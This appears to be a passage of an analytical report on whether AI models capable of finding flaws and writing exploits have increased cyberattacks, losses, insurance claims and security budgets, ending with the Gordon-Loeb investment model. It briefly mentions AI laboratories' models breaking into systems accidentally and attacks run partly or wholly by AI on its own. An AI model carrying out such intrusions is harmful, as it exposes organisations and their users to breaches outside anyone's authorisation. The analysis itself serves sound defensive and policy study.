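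The test may overstate the model's ability. The flaws were old enough to have appeared in its training data, and in a few cases it referred to published instructions. The two exploits that Anthropic described in detail also needed a permission that most well-secured machines disable. A one-day exploit is therefore a laboratory result, not the typical speed of criminals, though Google has seen hackers use language models to study patches.

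The other half of the race is how long companies take to install a patch, and neither the two weeks nor the 45 days measures that. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose a company installs patches 30 days after release and attackers need 14 days to write an exploit. Each flaw leaves it exposed for 16 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 29 days. Now suppose the company's suppliers also release five times as many patches, as Palo Alto Networks did in one release this spring. Total exposure becomes

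5 × 29 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 times

what it was. To get back to the old total, the company would have to install every patch about four days after release.

Pressure to patch quickly is a strong reason for a company to spend money, even if attacks do not increase. The company may want vulnerability management tools, or a firewall that can block attempts until the patch is installed. But it may need neither. Patches are usually free, many install themselves, and much of the remaining work is testing, which falls to staff. Testing is hard to skip, as the failed restarts after November's PHP patches suggest. Vendors therefore cannot count on a rush to patch to increase their sales.

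The sum also treats every exposed flaw as equally dangerous, but attackers use very few of them. VulnCheck knows of two that attackers have exploited among the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. The low number could mean that the flaws were of little use to criminals, or that defenders patched them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

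Attackers may have the advantage because they need only one flaw that one victim has failed to patch, while defenders have to deal with every flaw. AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write exploits, but people still need time to agree on a fix, test it and install it. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, says that one attacker "can create work for millions of defenders" and that speed makes this imbalance worse.

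The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that attackers have been short of exploits. Several of the accidental break-ins by AI laboratories' models needed only a weak password or a stolen credential, and a criminal who can log in doesn't need a new flaw in the operating system. An exploit also gets an intruder past only one barrier, and the tests provide little evidence about what happens next in a network that somebody is monitoring.

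Defenders can search for flaws first, because a software maker can run a model over its code before releasing it. It also has source code that outsiders often lack and, for now, better models than most criminals have. AISI tried several models on its own systems, and every one found something worth patching. Each repair also removes an old flaw for good. Carlini and colleagues liken AI searches for flaws to fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzing would help attackers, but it is now a standard defence. The researchers expect defenders to gain the advantage with AI too, after a "tumultuous" transition.

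The stock of flaws will shrink only if people fix old ones faster than new code adds more, and users then install the fixes. The open-source backlog is growing, and each new generation of models may find flaws in the same software that the last one missed. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings as duplicates, up from two in September, and presented this as a failure. If other people had found those flaws independently, the duplicates are also mild evidence that the supply is limited, which would help defenders. Separate searchers would rarely find the same flaws if the supply were endless.

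Both arguments are probably right about different companies. Mozilla owns its code, has paid engineers and can update most browsers automatically. A factory whose control software comes from a supplier that no longer exists has none of those advantages, so the attackers' argument fits it better. If the stock of old flaws does shrink, as the defenders' argument predicts, the rush to patch is temporary, and some of the subscriptions that security vendors sold at its height will not be renewed.

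### The warning of two "insane" years

Eleven days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported a warning from three well-known figures at the industry's RSA Conference: Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies; Mandia; and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command. Stamos expected things to be "pretty insane" for at least two to three years, and Mandia foresaw "a perfect storm for offense" over the next year or two. Both work for security companies, which benefit when customers believe such warnings, but some of their predictions were specific enough to check.

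Stamos said that AI was finding flaws at an exponential rate but could not yet turn them into exploits that got past modern protections, though it might be able to in six months to a year. Anthropic published exploits of that kind less than two weeks later, much sooner than he had suggested. The number of possible flaws on Anthropic's dashboard also rose by 65% between May and November, but two counts are not enough to tell whether the growth is exponential.

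He also said that once Chinese open models matched the American models of the day, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the skills of an elite researcher. On AISI's estimates of the lag, open models would have reached the March level by about July on short tasks and October on network attacks. Open models have therefore roughly caught up to that level, but his prediction about skills looks exaggerated, because Kimi K3 failed to produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws and an elite researcher would have produced at least one.

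Stamos's remaining forecast was that within a year, by March 2027, AI might write exploits on the level of EternalBlue, an American intelligence tool that leaked in 2017 and was used in two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record. The FreeBSD exploit already gives a similar kind of control, but over far fewer machines. Mandia's "perfect storm" is harder to check against laboratory results because it requires attackers to succeed more often against real companies. Eight months into the period he described, the models have clearly become as capable as the three expected, but there are only two known cases of exploitation among Anthropic's published finds, far short of what Mandia predicted.

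## Whether attacks and losses have grown

If criminals are using models like those in the laboratory tests, the effect should appear in records of harm, such as police complaints, breach investigations, ransom payments and insurance claims. Several organisations keep such records, but each counts something different, and many sell protection against the attacks they count. Most annual reports published in 2026 cover 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and its rivals existed, so evidence on the newest models comes mostly from a few months of counts by security companies and insurance brokers.

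### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which sells no security products, adds up the losses that victims of online crime report. Reported losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025, about five times the 2020 figure, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Reported losses ($bn) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 | |
| 2021 | 6.9 | +64% |
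| 2022 | 10.3 | +49% |
| 2023 | 12.5 | +21% |
| 2024 | 16.6 | +33% |
| 2025 | 20.9 | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so something other than chatbots was already pushing losses up. Complaints rose by just 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. Cryptocurrency is probably part of the explanation, since complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all losses. The FBI blames much of cryptocurrency investment fraud on criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour.

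The 2025 edition was also the first to count AI-related complaints, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Even if none of those losses would have happened without AI, total losses would still have risen by about 20% in 2025, instead of 26%. The FBI thinks the AI figures could be too low, and it is probably right, because victims of online fraud rarely know whether a person or a model wrote the messages they received.

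Most of these losses also have little to do with what security vendors sell. Fraud accounts for 85% of the total, and a person who puts money into a fake trading platform would not have bought a corporate firewall. The crimes that the FBI groups as "cyber threats" (data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and the hijacking of phone numbers) account for about $518 million, or 2.5%. Business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitated business account to redirect payments, adds $3 billion. Email protection and identity management can stop some of that, but even counting all of it brings the share to only 17%.

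The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses from about 3,600 complaints, but this figure is far too low. It normally leaves out lost business, wages and the cost of outside help, and some victims give no amount.

### Ransoms and floods of traffic

Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, estimates ransoms by following payments to digital wallets it has linked to criminal gangs. It put the worldwide total at $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. In early 2026 it raised the 2024 figure to about $890 million after finding more wallets, and estimated the 2025 total at about $820 million. The 2025 estimate is about 25 times what victims reported to the FBI, but the estimated total has not grown since 2023.

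One reason is that fewer victims pay. Coveware negotiates with gangs for victims and belongs to Veeam, which sells data backup. It reported that the share of victims it handled who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Verizon's investigators also found that ransom payments were declining, according to TeckNexus' *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

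The number of attacks appears to be rising. ZeroFox, which sells threat intelligence, counted about 718 ransomware and extortion incidents a month in the first ten months of 2026, up 25% from 573 a month in 2025. *Attackers Will Go After What Companies Already Trust, ZeroFox's 2027 Forecast Says* (Hinton, 2026) points out that two of the 13 recommendations in the accompanying ZeroFox report are to subscribe to the company's services.

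Counts like this usually rely on the websites where gangs name victims who have refused to pay, so they can rise when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. For example, if there are 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and 30% of victims in the first year pay quickly and stay off the websites, 700 names appear. If only 23% do so in the second year, 770 names appear, an increase of 10%. This could explain part of ZeroFox's 25%, though probably not all of it.

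None of these figures shows what share of attacks and losses is due to AI. A payment doesn't show how the attacker got in, and a gang that names a victim has no reason to describe its tools.

Denial-of-service attacks have grown fastest. Cloudflare, which sells protection against them, counted about 21 million in 2024, 47 million in 2025, and 18.2 million network-level attacks in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of this growth may come from Cloudflare's own expansion, since a company that filters more traffic sees more attacks. A burst of a few seconds also counts the same in these totals as an attack that keeps a hospital offline for a day. The totals do not show how many of the attacks involved AI.

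### What investigators find

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly study of breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents from 2025. In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The share was 14% in the 2024 edition and 20% in the 2025 edition. Exploiting vulnerabilities has now overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon connects the change to AI, which it says lets attackers exploit known flaws within hours instead of months.

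This fits the worry that AI makes exploits easier to develop, but another possible cause is that companies have become worse at patching. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38%. If more flaws stay unpatched, more attackers will get in through them, whatever tools they use. Exploits' share would also grow if companies got better at stopping attacks that use stolen passwords.

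Mandiant, an investigations firm that Google owns, found no such jump. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Exploits were the most common way attackers got in for the sixth year running, at 32%, compared with 33% the year before and 38% in 2023. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks and Verizon's sample is broader, so both may be right about their own cases. But a large increase in AI-written exploits in 2025 should have had some effect on Mandiant's figures too.

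Mandiant also measures dwell time, which is how long intruders are inside a network before anyone notices. The median rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to spies and to North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Gangs that break into companies also hand over access to other gangs much faster than before. The handover typically took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this to gangs working together directly, with the first installing the second's software during the break-in instead of advertising the access for sale. Much of the speed that commentators attribute to AI could have similarly ordinary causes.

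Mandiant reported that attackers use AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware faster. It did not say what share of cases involved AI, and it emphasized the human and systemic failures that let intruders in. Email phishing, the crime people most often associate with chatbots, fell from 14% of initial break-ins to 6%, while deception by phone rose to 11%. Some of those callers may have used cloned voices, but callers can also deceive people without AI.

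Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view in late 2026. It found that 88% of incidents at large organisations came through four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts and remote access services. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* that, according to the centre, state-backed attackers had lately relied mostly on known vulnerabilities rather than on AI that runs a whole attack by itself. This is evidence against the more dramatic accounts of AI-run attacks. It is weaker evidence against AI assistance, because an attacker who uses a model to guess a password still gets in by a familiar route.

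The most direct attempt to count AI's part in cyberattacks is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks in which, according to published reports, attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. It lists 5 cases for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly did the attack work wholly or partly on its own in 13 of the 80 cases in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026. The database classes half of its 289 cases as confirmed, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

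The list includes only cases that somebody noticed and wrote up, as its compilers warn. Vendors also had much more reason to publicize a chatbot's comments in a piece of malware in 2026 than in 2023. Still, more publicity alone would not obviously explain why the share of cases with more independent models rose from 16% to 45%. AI-run attacks have probably become more common, starting from almost none. The 177 cases on the list are very few compared with the million complaints the FBI receives in a year, and nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed for each one listed.

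### Asking the victims

Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. The British government, which sells no security products, runs a yearly Cyber Security Breaches Survey that asks a random sample of businesses whether they noticed a breach or attack in the past 12 months. The share that had noticed one shows no steady rise. It was 39% in 2022, 32% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Most of those businesses had noticed only phishing, and a business can answer yes even if an employee simply deleted a deceptive email. Ransomware is much rarer but rose from under 0.5% of businesses in 2024 to 1% in 2025. Because the survey measures only what businesses notice, better training could raise the overall share and more convincing emails could lower it.

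Surveys that ask about money have a worse problem, which Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft described in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each person in the sample then stands for 200,000 others. If one of them falsely reports a loss of $50,000, the estimate for the whole population rises by

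$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion.

In a survey of 1,000 people, one false report of a loss raises the estimate, and the other 999 answers cannot cancel it out because nobody can report a loss below zero. In an opinion poll, by contrast, mistakes in one direction tend to offset mistakes in the other. A true answer can also distort the total. If one person in a million loses $50,000, a sample of 1,000 will usually include none of these victims and the estimate will be too low, but if it happens to include one, the estimate will be a thousand times too high. The FBI's totals avoid this problem because the bureau adds up complaints without scaling them, but they leave out victims who do not complain.

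Large thefts can dominate even an accurate total. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to 29% of all the losses victims reported to the FBI for 2025. A chart of yearly losses that includes this theft will show a jump in 2026 whether or not other victims lost more.

In March 2026 the consulting firm BCG and the research company GLG surveyed 302 security leaders. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports that 89% had experienced AI-enabled attacks in the previous year. The impact was significant for 35% of companies, moderate for 44% and insignificant for 10%. BCG advises companies and investors on this market, and it tells investors in the article that AI is "fueling more demand" for security firms.

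It is hard to see how so many companies could know that their attackers used AI. An investigator can sometimes establish this, for instance when malware contacts a language model, when someone has recorded a fake video call, or when the model's supplier finds the attackers' activity in its logs. A typical victim has only an email in fluent English or signs of an intruder who moved quickly, and skilled people could write such emails and move that quickly before 2022. According to BCG's own slides, 80% of organisations apparently could not identify what an AI-powered phishing attack would look like in their own systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 69% of them reported an AI-enabled attack but could not recognise one of the most common kinds.

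The category is also broader than the word "attack" implies. BCG's article uses "AI-enabled threats" in the heading and "AI-enabled attacks" in the sentence below it. The chart behind the figure includes employees' use of unapproved AI tools and data leaks into such tools, both of which BCG classes as insider negligence. The 89% seems to combine these with real attacks, so it may include a company whose only problem was an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot. The figure is close to worthless as a measure of attacks, but it is good evidence of what security leaders believe, and their beliefs can be enough to get security spending approved.

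In an April 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, researchers from MIT and the security vendor Safe Security said that AI was behind about 80% of ransomware attacks. They examined some 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed 80.83% of those in 2024 to groups that used AI. This method classifies an attack by whether the group behind it used AI, rather than whether the attack itself did. If six groups carried out 80 of every 100 attacks, and each had at some time used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, the method would produce 80% even if AI had played no part in 79 of the 80 attacks.

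Even the list of gangs was unreliable. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who follows many of them, called the paper ridiculous and said it labelled almost every major group as a user of AI without evidence. He noted that it even described Emotet as AI-driven, although that malware predates the current models by years. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, was equally dismissive. In the autumn of 2025, MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and posted a notice that it was being revised following recent reviews. The figure therefore has no evidence behind it, though articles that repeated it still circulate.

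### What insurers pay

Insurers have a good reason to count carefully, since they lose money if they misjudge the risk. They are not neutral, because fear of attacks also increases demand for insurance, and some insurers sell security services. But a claim is better evidence than a survey answer, because someone has to show that a loss occurred before the insurer pays.

The broadest American figures come from the NAIC, the state regulators' association. Hinton reports that US-based insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, up 20%. The number of policies grew by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. That fall somewhat overstates the improvement, because most of the new policies were endorsements, which add a small amount of cyber cover to another business policy and bring in few large claims. Primary policies, which companies buy specifically for cyber cover, grew by 13.6%. If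 every claim had come from these, claims per primary policy would have risen by about 6%. The true change in frequency is probably somewhere between the two figures, and neither is a surge. Overall claim frequency among the insurer Coalition's customers was also roughly stable from 2022 to 2025, according to Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*.

Severity, the average cost of a claim, changed more, and in opposite directions. These figures are from the insurer Chubb, which the NAIC cites.

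| Chubb's customers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies: claims per 100 policies | 15 | 10 |
| Large companies: average claim | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| Small and midsize companies: average claim | $215,000 | $142,000 |

Harm to large companies (those with revenue of at least $1 billion) grew, because a fall in the number of incidents only partly offset a sharp rise in their average cost. A hundred policies would have cost Chubb about $33 million in 2024 and $44 million in 2025, an increase of a third. This pattern fits better with gangs choosing richer victims, which they might do with or without AI, than with AI mainly letting criminals launch more attacks at lower cost.

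Business email compromise is the exception, with claims among Coalition's customers becoming 30% more frequent in late 2025 and continuing to rise in 2026. Woods thinks AI is contributing, because it used to take a lot of manual work to write the messages, steal the credentials and search the victim's inbox for invoices worth redirecting. Criminals can now rent EvilTokens, a service that appeared in February 2026 and uses AI for phishing. This increase is the best evidence in the claims data of an effect from AI, because it is in the crime where AI saves the most labour.

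American cyber insurance rates, however, fell for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026. Rates can fall even if insurers think the danger is growing.

Competition is one reason cyber insurance prices fell. Capital is plentiful, and in 2025 insurers sold more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of an enormous event on to investors. Prices had also jumped after the ransomware wave of 2021, so they had room to come down. Insurers set prices mainly from past claims, usually for a year at a time, so a premium agreed in March 2026 could not reflect what happened in October.

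Standard cyber policies often exclude or limit losses from staff who are tricked into sending money, and these may be the losses that AI increases most. Insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, so large losses could occur without appearing in insurers' claims.

The loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims, is similarly ambiguous. It rose from 48.7% to 53% in 2025, the highest since the ransomware wave. But lower prices raise the ratio even if claims stay the same, and an 8% price cut would have produced the whole increase. The credit rating agency AM Best has warned that falling prices and rising losses could leave insurers charging too little. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Moody's, another rating agency, found that AI had so far amplified existing techniques without creating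 new categories of threat.

More recent insurance data is worse. The insurance broker Marsh told Reuters that its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. In Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI. The difference is too large to be chance if the incidents were independent, but they may not have been, because one flaw in a popular product can hit dozens of clients in the same week. Two fortnights are also weak evidence of a trend. Coalition also warned in November that AI could raise claims and premiums (Underhill, *Coalition*, 2026). If it does, the increase should start to appear in the prices of policies renewed in 2027.

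### When the responders were fully booked

Companies call incident responders after a break-in to find and remove the intruder and restore their systems. In November 2026, several news organisations reported that response firms had run out of staff. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, described a man who spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the response firms he rang for help were at capacity. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) relayed an NBC News report that some organisations had been unable to get emergency help.

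*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the fullest account, a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. The industry had already named October "Black October". These are the firms that gave a figure for growth.

| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers | Five times as many |
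| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025 |
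| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on October 2025 |

Without the two firms that counted calls and requests, the median increase is about two-thirds. All of these firms sell help with attacks and would benefit from reporting a surge, which makes the flat results from Sophos and Huntress more credible. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek also doubted that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. His firm's extra cases were minor intrusions, and the number of severe ones had not changed. Some of the coverage was less careful. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, began by saying that breaches had doubled, although that was the top of the survey's range of 30% to 100%.

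Calls to responders rose more than incidents did, as would be expected. When serious PHP flaws that AI had helped to find came to light in October, some European governments took websites offline, and companies called to ask whether they were exposed. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes a team that spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits for these flaws and found that many of the exploits did not work. The shortage of responders also inflates the number of calls, because a victim that three firms turn away before a fourth accepts it makes four requests about one breach.

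Whether response firms are fully booked is therefore a poor measure of how much attacks have grown. Suppose a firm has enough staff for 100 cases a month and normally receives 95, so it turns nobody away. If requests rise by 40%, it receives 133 and turns away 33. A moderate rise in demand can cause a sharp jump in refusals, like the one at Sygnia, which rejected as many victims on one day in October as it had between January and June.

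If requests stay at 95 but each case takes 23% more hours, the firm can handle only 81 cases and has to turn away 14, even with no increase in attacks. Sophos's billable hours rose by that percentage while its number of incidents stayed flat. Longer cases do seem to be part of the reason firms turn away work. Troy Bettencourt of Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that investigations that once needed a single consultant now need teams of five to 20.

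Even after these corrections, October was probably a bad month. Most of the firms that counted incidents saw large increases, they work in different countries, and Marsh's figures came from insurance clients rather than from responders. The increase may also have begun well before the autumn. In *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (Hinton, 2026), Max Henderson of Kroll said that every month of 2026 had brought more attacks than the last. Beek also described a climb lasting all year. If they are right, the increase started before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the newest models cannot be its whole cause. Responders also cited the return of some ransomware gangs from their usual summer lull as another cause.

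### Telling AI's effect from other causes

Attacks can increase because companies put more of their business online, cryptocurrency makes stolen money easier to move, gangs cooperate better or political tensions rise. Recorded attacks can also increase because a security company has won more customers. Researchers would need comparisons that hold these factors constant to isolate AI's effect.

A fixed panel would prevent growth in a vendor's business from being mistaken for growth in crime. Researchers would follow the same few thousand organisations every month and keep the same definition of an incident. Almost none of the 2026 figures come from such a panel. The British government's survey comes closest because it uses a random sample, but it is yearly and depends on what businesses notice.

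Comparing crimes would help separate AI's effect from the other causes. If AI is responsible, crimes where it saves a lot of labour should grow faster than crimes where it saves little. Coalition's claims fit this, with email compromise up 30% while the overall rate had been stable. But the comparison isolates AI's effect only if nothing else changed email crime at the same time. A well-designed phishing service could raise the number of victims even without AI, and EvilTokens is a new service as well as an AI tool, so AI cannot explain the whole 30%.

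Investigators could also take a random sample of break-ins and check each one for the same traces of AI, reporting the cases where they found none. Without those cases, they cannot calculate what share of break-ins involved AI. When Anthropic or OpenAI shuts out a criminal group, it could use information that nobody else has to help investigators find out whether the group's attacks became rarer in the following weeks. If they did not, the group probably found the model convenient but did not need it. This test would not work for groups that run open models on their own computers or switch to one after being shut out.

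Attacks rose in October 2026, when capable models were widely available, but the PHP flaws also became public that month, so the timing alone does not show whether criminals used AI in the attacks. If they exploited the flaws with conventional tools, AI still increased the number of attacks by finding the flaws, even though none of the attacks used AI. Faster patching would limit that kind of harm, but restricting what criminals can do with AI models would not.

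## How much more companies spend on security, and how much they should

A company that expects twice as much damage from attacks should usually spend more on security, but less than twice as much, because each added protection does less good than the one before. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) builds this idea into a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The model can't give a company its exact budget, since nobody knows all its inputs, but it shows how the best budget changes when attacks become more likely, more damaging or harder to stop. This makes it a rough standard for judging the growth in security budgets.

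### The Gordon-Loeb model

Vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds against the company's existing defences. Potential loss, L, is the damage a successful attack would do, multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. If a successful attack would cost $20 million and there is a 50% chance that someone will attempt one, L is $10 million. Spending, z, is the amount the company spends on additional defences.

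In the simpler of the two formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, the vulnerability that remains after spending z is

v / (az + 1)^b,

where a and b describe how well the spending works. When b is 1, the company can halve its vulnerability by spending 1/a dollars.

The company wants to keep the sum of its remaining expected loss and its spending as low as possible:

vL / (az + 1)^b + z.

One more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by abvL / (az + 1)^(b+1). The company should go on spending until that saving has fallen to one dollar, which happens when (az + 1)^(b+1) = abvL. Solving for z gives

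best z = ((abvL)^(1/(b+1)) − 1) / a.

If abvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the company should add nothing.

Take a company with v = 0.6, L = $10 million, a = 0.00001 and b = 1. Without extra spending, it expects to lose 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million. The first $100,000 halves its vulnerability to 30% and saves $3 million. The second $100,000 brings it down to 20% and saves $1 million. The seventh saves $107,000, barely more than it costs, and the eighth saves only $83,000. The formula puts the best spending at

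(√60 − 1) / 0.00001 ≈ $675,000.

If AI doubles the potential loss to $20 million, by making attacks either twice as likely or twice as damaging, the best level of spending rises by 48%, to (√120 − 1) / 0.00001 ≈ $995,000. With b above 1, the percentage increase would be smaller.

At $675,000, the company spends 11% of the loss it would otherwise expect. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both of their formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of that loss.

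In their other formula, the remaining vulnerability is v^(az+1). With the same L and a, this formula implies that a company with a vulnerability of 98% should spend about $3.4 million, but one at 99% should spend nothing, because spending does so little to protect a system that almost any attacker can enter. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company may do better to concentrate on information of moderate vulnerability.

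How much a company should spend on security can depend as much on the protection each dollar buys as on the size of the danger. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, gives the example of a fictional maker of household appliances. Using the model, the company spends $4 million on a database worth $100 million that has a 20% chance of a breach, but only $3 million on an equally valuable database with an 80% chance. This is because the guide assumes that spending on the second database reduces risk faster and that further spending soon adds little protection.

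### When each dollar protects less

Doubling L doesn't change how effective the company's defences are, but AI may also weaken them. For example, a product that recognises known malicious programs protects its owner less if attackers can use AI to rewrite those programs in minutes. In the model this means a smaller a, so halving the vulnerability costs more. The table keeps the other numbers from the example, with L at $10 million.

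| Cost of halving the vulnerability (1/a) | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $675,000 | $775,000 |
| $200,000 | $895,000 | $1.10 million |
| $500,000 | $1.23 million | $1.73 million |
| $1.5 million | $1.50 million | $3.00 million |
| $3 million | $1.24 million | $4.24 million |
| $5 million | $477,000 | $5.48 million |
| $6 million | 0 | $6.00 million |

At first the company spends more to make up for weaker protection. The best amount to spend peaks at $1.5 million and then falls, reaching zero when halving the vulnerability costs as much as the whole expected loss. At that point the company would do better to accept the risk, buy insurance or take the information offline. Security vendors would therefore gain from AI that makes their products somewhat less effective, but lose from AI that makes them nearly useless.

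AI could also improve the products. If a new tool worked twice as well, halving the vulnerability for $50,000, the best level of spending would fall from $675,000 to about $498,000. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods, allows sudden jumps in how well spending works, and also finds that the best level of spending can fall after a technological shift. So even a company that sets its budget perfectly may spend less because of AI, and the model alone can't show which of these effects is larger.

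### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb stated most of the model's limits themselves. It covers a single period and a single threat, so it can't be used to decide when to spend. They also assumed that the company cares only about the average result, not the risk of ruin, which is why they excluded catastrophic losses. A company that one bad attack could bankrupt may sensibly spend more than the amount the formula gives.

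The Gordon-Loeb model's original conditions also don't guarantee the 37% ceiling. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found a formula that satisfies all of them and requires spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he loosened one technical condition, the figure came arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples resemble threats that a large enough sum almost eliminates, which makes spending that much worthwhile. He also pointed out that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas describes a real system.

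The Gordon-Loeb model leaves out the attacker's decisions, which may be its most important omission where AI is concerned. In the model, a company can reduce its vulnerability but not how often it is attacked. Real criminals choose targets by weighing the likely gain against the work involved, and AI reduces the work. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who makes this calculation. The defender's best level of spending then tends to be higher and can reach the whole potential loss. It can also jump between everything and nothing when the initial vulnerability changes slightly.

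The timing of spending also matters, because attacks come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a widespread flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one simulation, earlier attacks trigger about 60% of all attacks. In the model, a company that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one that fixes its budget in advance. October 2026, when the PHP flaws became public, looked like such a burst. But most companies can't adjust their spending this closely, because they have yearly budgets and long subscriptions.

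Callegaro and colleagues also model defences as losing value over time, so a company must replace what it loses each year to keep the same level of protection. If AI raised the annual loss from 20% to 40%, the company would have to spend twice as much to maintain that level. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a lasting rise in security spending, though nobody has measured how fast AI makes defences lose value.

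### How companies set their budgets in practice

To use the formula, a company would have to know a and b, and it usually can't. Rue, Pfleeger and Ortiz (2007), in *A Framework for Classifying and Comparing Models of Cyber Security Investment*, attributed the difficulty of allocating money partly to uncertainty about threats and about how well protections work. A single buyer learns very little from experience. Suppose a product halves the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 5%. In a given year, about 95 out of 100 companies that buy it will avoid a serious breach, but so will about 90 out of 100 that don't. A CISO whose company had no serious breach that year therefore cannot tell whether the product prevented one.

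Vendors know more about their products than buyers do, and some exaggerate. BCG warned in August 2026 that many vendors "overpromise on offerings that don't truly leverage AI and don't deliver better outcomes". IANS's researchers told Jones that vendors were adding AI features to make money from the hype and that security teams were being flooded with tools.

Suppose that half of the products on sale work as well as in the model's example, half do nothing, and the company can't tell which is which. Every dollar then brings half the expected benefit, and the best amount to spend falls from $675,000 to about $448,000. An honest vendor suffers most, because a good product costs more to develop but buyers won't pay more for it than for a bad one. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. Good products can disappear from such a market because their makers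 can't recover the development costs.

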